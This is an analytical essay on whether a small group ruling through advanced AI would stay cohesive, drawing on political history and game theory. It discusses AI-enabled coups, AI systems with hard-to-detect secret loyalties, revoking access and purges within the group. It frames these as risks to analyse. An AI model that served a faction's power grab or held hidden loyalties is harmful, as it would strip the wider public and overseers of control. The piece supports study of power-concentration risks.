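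Selfishness alone does not explain the cartel violence, either. Kenyan politicians changed parties for their own benefit, and most of them survived. A trafficker who leaves a cartel, however, cannot go to court to divide its property, and his former partners know enough to have him killed or arrested. Revenge and family loyalty also drove the cartel wars of 2008 and 2024, so even these groups did not act only for money.

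Interest-driven splits seem easier to reverse than value-driven ones. Kenyan politicians went back to KANU as soon as it won, and Mexican cartels have allied with groups they had recently been fighting. The Mormon churches, however, stayed apart even after the practice that divided them ended. A few examples can't establish a rule, but someone who left for a better offer can be drawn back the same way, while someone who left because they believed the group had betrayed its purpose would have to take back that accusation to return.

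### What else could explain the difference?

Researchers cannot observe motives, so they rely on indirect evidence. Levitsky and Way classify a party by how it came to power, and Weinstein looks at what a group could offer its recruits. Neither method shows what members wanted years later. By 2000 many leaders in Zimbabwe had farms and businesses to lose, and some could have faced prosecution under a new government. They might have stood by Mugabe out of wartime loyalty, or because no opposition party could offer them as much. They kept their own rewards while the economy collapsed, so their support for him during the crisis fits either motive.

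Selection is another problem. Suppose 100 rebel movements start a war, 30 of them united from the beginning and 70 divided. If ten of the united movements and two of the divided ones win, ten of the 12 new governments will be united. Someone who studied only those governments might conclude that war had united them, although all ten were united before it began. Levitsky and Way did check 219 short-lived leaders for revolutionary governments that fell within a year, and found two. That check leaves out movements that never took power, such as Algeria's Islamists, who turned on one another.

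Studies of groups in power, rebels and parties also measure different things, and success in one does not guarantee success in another:

| Ruling party | Did its leaders stay together? | Did it keep power? |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party under Stalin, Soviet Union | No schism, but mass purges | Yes |
| Sandinistas, Nicaragua, in the 1980s | Yes, with no public schism | No, it lost the election of 1990 |
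| KANU, Kenya, in the early 1990s | No, many politicians left | Yes, until 2002 |
| United National Independence Party, Zambia | No, many politicians left | No, it lost the election of 1991 |

The Sandinistas came to power in a revolution and stayed united through a civil war and a severe economic crisis, but voters still removed them. KANU lost much of its leadership and won anyway, because its opponents were even more divided. How long a party governs is therefore a poor guide to how united it is, especially if it can rig elections or kill its critics.

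## A small group in control of advanced AI

Hardly anyone has asked whether a small group that controlled advanced AI would stay united. Little has been written even about how such a group might come to power. In *New 80k problem profile*, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes an introduction to the subject as one of the only write-ups of the overall risk. *Extreme power concentration* estimates that perhaps a dozen people work on the problem full-time.

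Discussions of this scenario usually give conflict inside the group only a line or two. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists "internal power grabs" among the crises that a centralised AI project should plan for. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar mentioned that power struggles inside an AI company or government might leave only a handful of people in charge.

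These writers make claims about what AI could do. The implications for a ruling group's cohesion are mostly inferred from research on parties, sects and juntas, and no group of this kind has existed to test them. The inferences also assume that AI systems reliably do what their controllers want, which *Extreme power concentration* acknowledges would be hard to achieve.

### Fewer people to keep loyal

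Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people with systems loyal to one person or a small group. A ruler could eventually replace their closest allies too.

The winning coalition would then shrink to the people who can give the systems orders or block someone else's orders. If that is only one person, there is no group to split. A group rules only if its members have to share control, for example because the systems act only on orders that several of them have approved.

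A very small coalition that controls advanced AI has few relationships to manage and no army to pay or persuade. But its members are also less useful to one another, because AI can do work they would otherwise do. This weakens a protection against expulsion, since committed comrades have less reason than selfish partners to expel someone whose work they value.

Suppose a group has five members, and each does 1 unit of work for the cause. Four of them think the other one is slightly misguided and value that member's work at 0.99 units. They would be foolish to expel that member, because they would lose almost a full unit of work. Now suppose the group also has AI systems that do 10,000 units of work, and each member directs 2,000 of those units. If the four value each unit the misguided member directs at 0.99, they lose 20 units by leaving that member in charge of them. If they expelled the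 member and directed those systems themselves, they would lose less than 1 unit of human work. The disagreement is no larger than before, but the four now gain by expelling the member, provided that is easy to do.

Friendship might still protect the comrade. But a group that no longer fears mutinies, strikes or elections has also lost one possible reason to stay together.

### Leaving with nothing

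Communists in Turin and Trotskyists in London could leave their organisations and start new ones with whoever followed them. A member of a group that rules through shared AI systems may have no followers and nothing to take along. If the other members revoke that person's access, he or she cannot call on loyal soldiers or threaten a strike.

Members who left the group would lose about as much as anyone can lose, which should keep dissenters from leaving. But everyone would also know that being shut out of the AI means losing just as much, so a faction that expects to lose has a reason to act first. A disagreement that would split an ordinary party is therefore more likely to end in a purge or a struggle for control of the AI. This is an inference, but something similar happened to the Bolsheviks once dissenters had no other party to join.

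Even a self-interested member might refuse to give up access to the AI for a generous pension, because someone with no power cannot make the others keep paying it. A member who cares only about the cause can accept losing office if the winners will pursue the same goal. Committed members therefore fear exclusion most when they no longer trust the others to pursue that goal.

How the group could split depends largely on how it arranges its AI systems. If each member controls a separate set of systems, and can run and defend it alone, a dissenter can leave with a working share, and the group could split much as the Icarians did in 1878. If all the systems run in one place and a majority decides who may use them, the minority cannot take any of them if it leaves.

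The group could also require several people to approve any important action, including the removal of a member. *Extreme power concentration* suggests this requirement as a way to protect public institutions, but the same requirement could also protect rulers from one another. However, it would let a few members block a decision the others consider urgent.

Members would have to believe the rule was real. Forethought warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are very hard to detect. A member who suspects that the shared systems secretly serve a colleague may strike first, even if the suspicion is wrong.

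### From doctrine to instructions

A political party can campaign for "a just society" for decades without deciding exactly what that means, but a group that wants AI systems to build one has to give them instructions, or at least decide who will answer the systems' questions.

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In one, a committee of company leaders and government officials controls a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. A passage quoted in *AI 202X* describes the committee's questions about the Spec, the document that sets out how its AI should behave. The members ask whether the Spec could balance everyone's interests equally, whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, and whether the Spec should be a compromise that gives each member's view equal weight. The scenario is fiction, so it illustrates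 the problem but doesn't show how likely it is.

Even people who share a precise doctrine may disagree about what instructions to give an AI. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, describes two hypothetical people who both accept classical utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Some of the experiences they would have to compare are ones nobody has ever had.

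AI advisers might help the members reach agreement. According to the essay, this is more likely if there is a correct morality to discover, although people might learn it and still not want to follow it. If there isn't one, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. The essay also points out that politicians choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out. Five rulers who chose their AI advisers this way could each become more certain of a different position.

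An interest-driven group's document is easier to write because, although members can argue about what counts towards "a fifth each", they can measure most of it.

Having to write instructions could also help a committed group if it starts early. Members who discover a serious disagreement before they have any power can still separate without losing much. They can also agree on how to settle later disputes while nobody knows who will be in the minority, or tell the AI systems to leave some questions open.

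### Decisions that may be permanent

*AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a group in power could stay there indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue its goals. If this is right, the losers of a dispute inside the group might never get another chance.

Suppose a minority has a 40 per cent chance of winning each time the group votes on its doctrine, whatever happened in earlier votes. If the group votes every five years, the chance that the minority loses ten times in a row is 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6 per cent. If one vote settles the question for good, the minority's chance of losing forever is 60 per cent. Members who would have accepted a defeat and waited for the next vote then have a reason to prevent the single vote from happening.

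Permanence probably matters most to value-driven members, because many causes concern people who will live long after the rulers are dead. An interest-driven member mainly needs safety and comfort for one lifetime. That member would still fear permanently losing access, but would have less reason to care what the systems did a thousand years later.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that people who worry that such an arrangement would be permanent underestimate the institutions that have helped liberal societies avoid crises predicted in the past. But the institutions they defend are markets and democratic government, and a small group that ruled through AI might no longer be controlled by either. Their argument gives more reason to doubt that such a group would come to power than to expect that its decisions could be reversed once it had.

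The group could also keep its decisions reversible. Rodriguez and Cox introduce *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by Kokotajlo's team in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, spread the technology's power widely and keep the transition reversible. The plan is for the whole world rather than a ruling committee, but a committee that could revisit its decisions would have less to fight over at any one time.

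### Would great wealth keep the peace?

According to *Convergence and Compromise*, the people who decide how to use advanced AI could be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. The paper predicts that most selfish wants will be satisfied sooner than moral or ideological ones. A second palace adds less to its owner's life than the first, but someone who wants to create happy lives may value the billionth such life as much as the first.

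This difference affects how much risk a member would take for a bigger share. Suppose five members each control 1 million units of wealth. Four of them could expel the fifth and have 1.25 million each, but a plotter who fails would keep only 1 unit.

- A value-driven member to whom every unit matters equally would gain 250,000 units or lose nearly 1 million. The plot is worth joining if its chance of success is above 80 per cent.
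- A selfish member might get the same satisfaction from each doubling of wealth. Success is then worth about a third of a doubling, while failure costs about twenty doublings, so the chance of success would have to be above 98 per cent.

If the others' projects seem almost as good, the value-driven member's threshold is still 80 per cent, but a successful plot gains much less. If a unit in the others' hands is worth 0.99 of a unit in the member's own, success gains the equivalent of only 2,500 units. A fight that destroyed a thousandth of the group's wealth would lose more than the plot gained. Small differences over doctrine can therefore justify a purge that takes only one vote, but they are a poor reason for a war that would destroy some of the group's wealth.

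Great wealth should therefore reduce conflict between selfish partners more than between committed ones, and it cannot settle disagreements about what the future should be for. But some selfish wants have no limit either. *Convergence and Compromise* mentions people who want ever more years of bliss, collect galaxies, or want more giant works of art than a rival has. Two rivals cannot both satisfy that last want. The essay also estimates that billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of the income their wealth could produce, which is weak evidence that very rich people do not soon run out of other uses for money.

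A group may find it easier to agree on shares before its members are rich. Someone who still lacks comfort and safety may accept a deal that guarantees both. Once that person has them, their remaining wants may have no limit.

### Promises enforced by AI

Selfish partners keep expelling one another partly because nobody can enforce a promise to stop. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. For example, the members of a ruling group might set their AI systems to refuse any order to remove a member, and use other systems to watch for plots.

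This could help an interest-driven group a great deal, but only if everyone makes the promise together. Part of the group could use the same technology to carry out a purge. In the earlier example of three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5, an enforceable agreement between the two weaker members would let them safely expel the strongest.

Enforcement is less useful for disputes over values, because a system can enforce only what members can specify. It can check whether a faction received two-fifths of the computing power, but members may disagree about what it means to use that power in the spirit of the doctrine.

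Monitoring could also make a purity spiral worse. The United Red Army's members could at least keep their doubts to themselves. A group that recorded everything its members said would give accusers a constant supply of small failings to cite, and moderates would find it harder to confide in one another.

AI could make threats, as well as promises, more believable. In another example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. She threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice, whether or not he gives in. Value-driven members are especially vulnerable because a rival can threaten anything they care about, however distant. The essay leaves open whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

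### Dividing the future between rival values

Despite these problems, a committed group might survive a disagreement over doctrine. If AI gave the group enormous resources, its members would have far more to trade with one another than the members of any church or party have had.

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one example, Victoria cares especially about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice, and both think the world is better as a result. Direct opponents can trade too. Two people who were about to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign could instead send the $2,000 to a charity they both support.

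Ord also considers one-off choices, such as which of two projects a pair of people should work on together. They can toss a coin, or the person whose project they choose can redirect some donations to a charity the other prefers. Because this side payment goes to a cause rather than a person, it might offend people with sacred values less than an offer of money would.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) applies similar reasoning to struggles for power. Rivals with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one of them takes everything.

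*Convergence and Compromise* extends the idea to other galaxies. Suppose most people want a good version of ordinary human life, while a smaller group wants the greatest possible total of wellbeing. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second could have every other galaxy within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, because the first group has little use for more space. Groups with different values can sometimes share the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

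Some disputes, like the earlier one over two programmes that needed 70 units each, look indivisible only because there is too little to divide.

Trade works less well between people who want almost the same thing. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, no single act of worship satisfies both. Either could gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. *Convergence and Compromise* calls this a "narcissism of small differences". It could be a particular problem for a group with a shared doctrine, whose members may want to use the same resources in slightly different ways.

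Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (February 2026) explains why having few traders also limits the gains from trade. If two people each control a galaxy and always want more, a perfect compromise gives each of them almost everything they want from both galaxies, which is at most twice what they would have had alone.

Larger groups can gain much more by contributing to something they all value a little. In the article's example, a million people each own a galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. If they all choose the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies of it instead of one galaxy of simulations, which is a thousandfold gain.

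With five people, each gets only five times as much of the shared good. They would gain by switching from private projects to the shared good only if each valued it more than a fifth as much as a private project. A group with a real common cause could easily meet this condition, but people who mainly wanted monuments to themselves probably would not. The article recommends distributing power widely, partly because larger numbers make such cooperation more worthwhile.

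Ord considers the need for trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade, even when the bargain is a good one. Monitoring could show whether Paul had stopped eating meat, but not whether he would have stopped anyway. Similarly, a member of a ruling group could invent a plan that the others would find offensive, to win a concession for dropping it.

Each side also has to tolerate what the other does with its share. Someone who thinks the other side's plan is an abomination may object to it even in a distant galaxy. A bargain among five rulers reflects only their values, so they could live in peace with one another and ignore everyone else. *Convergence and Compromise* counts concentrated power as an obstacle to a good future because a small group is less likely to include someone with the right values.

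### A trusted arbiter

A group that could neither agree nor divide its resources might ask an AI system to interpret its doctrine. *All Watched Over* (2026) discusses a related suggestion by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI systems aligned with human values might one day decide how to distribute resources to people.

An AI arbiter could draw on every text the group accepted and apply the same reasoning to each member's case. If everyone recognised it as the only interpreter, an ambitious member could not take over the doctrine by winning control of a newspaper or a committee. The arbiter could also look for trades between members that they had missed.

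But someone has to decide how the arbiter will weigh the texts, and members who dislike its ruling can blame that decision. Members might also promise to accept the ruling, then back out when they expect to lose, as one side did before the Committee for a Workers' International could hold its congress.

Even an arbiter that was right might fail to persuade the group. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that most people probably wouldn't quickly accept conclusions they would reach on their own only after very long reflection. It compares explaining such conclusions to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. An arbiter would have an easier job in an interest-driven group, where it could mostly check accounts.

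### Five people with equal access

Suppose five people have equal access to AI systems that do all the work they need done. The systems control 100 units of resources, and a majority of those with access can revoke anyone else's access.

At first the five members are together only for the spoils, and each takes 20 units. The theory of stable coalitions predicts that four of them will expel the fifth and take 25 units each, leaving the fifth with nothing, even though nobody disagreed about anything. The expulsions stop there because a group of four members with equal power is stable.

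But before the plot forms, nobody knows who the fifth will be. Each member has a four-in-five chance of gaining 5 units and a one-in-five chance of losing 20, so the average gain is zero. Members should prefer a ban on expulsions if losing 20 units would hurt them more than four times as much as gaining 5 would help. *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support protections against a seizure of power if they don't know who would win.

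The outcome depends on whether the five can make a binding promise before four of them make a private deal. If the AI systems will remove a member only when all five agree, the group stays together. Wealth alone does not keep it together, because a member who is content with 20 units may still join a plot for fear of being its target.

Suppose the same five share a cause and want nothing for themselves. As long as they agree on the instructions, nobody gains by expelling anyone. Then they discover that three want to use the resources for people who live much as we do now, while two want to create new kinds of digital minds. Each side assigns a value of 1 to a unit of resources spent in its own way. The table gives the value of each outcome to a member of the majority, then to a member of the minority.

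| Value of a unit spent the other side's way | The majority controls all 100 units | The sides divide them 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (almost as good) | 100 and 90 | 96 and 94 |
| 0 (worthless) | 100 and 0 | 60 and 40 |
| −1 (actively bad) | 100 and −100 | 20 and −20 |

In all three cases, the majority does best by taking everything. If it can revoke the minority's access, it has no material reason to share. If it has to fight to take everything, it should divide the resources whenever it would lose more than 4 units by fighting in the first case, 40 in the second or 80 in the third. The minority also has far more reason to fight in the third case than in the first.

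A rule that requires all five to agree would prevent a purge, as it did when they shared only the spoils. But the group might stay together formally and still be unable to reach a decision. If each side thinks the other's plan is actively bad, the minority would rather leave the resources unused, which is worth 0, than accept a division worth −20.

The table also assumes that both sides always want more. If the majority needed only 5 units and did not object to digital minds, it could leave the other 95 to the minority, and both sides would get nearly everything they wanted. So when the two sides share values, the outcome depends on who can revoke access, whether their plans compete for the same resources, and whether each side can tolerate the other's plan.

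Real members would probably have both motives. One of the three might care little about digital minds but still vote to exclude their supporters so that fewer people share the palaces.
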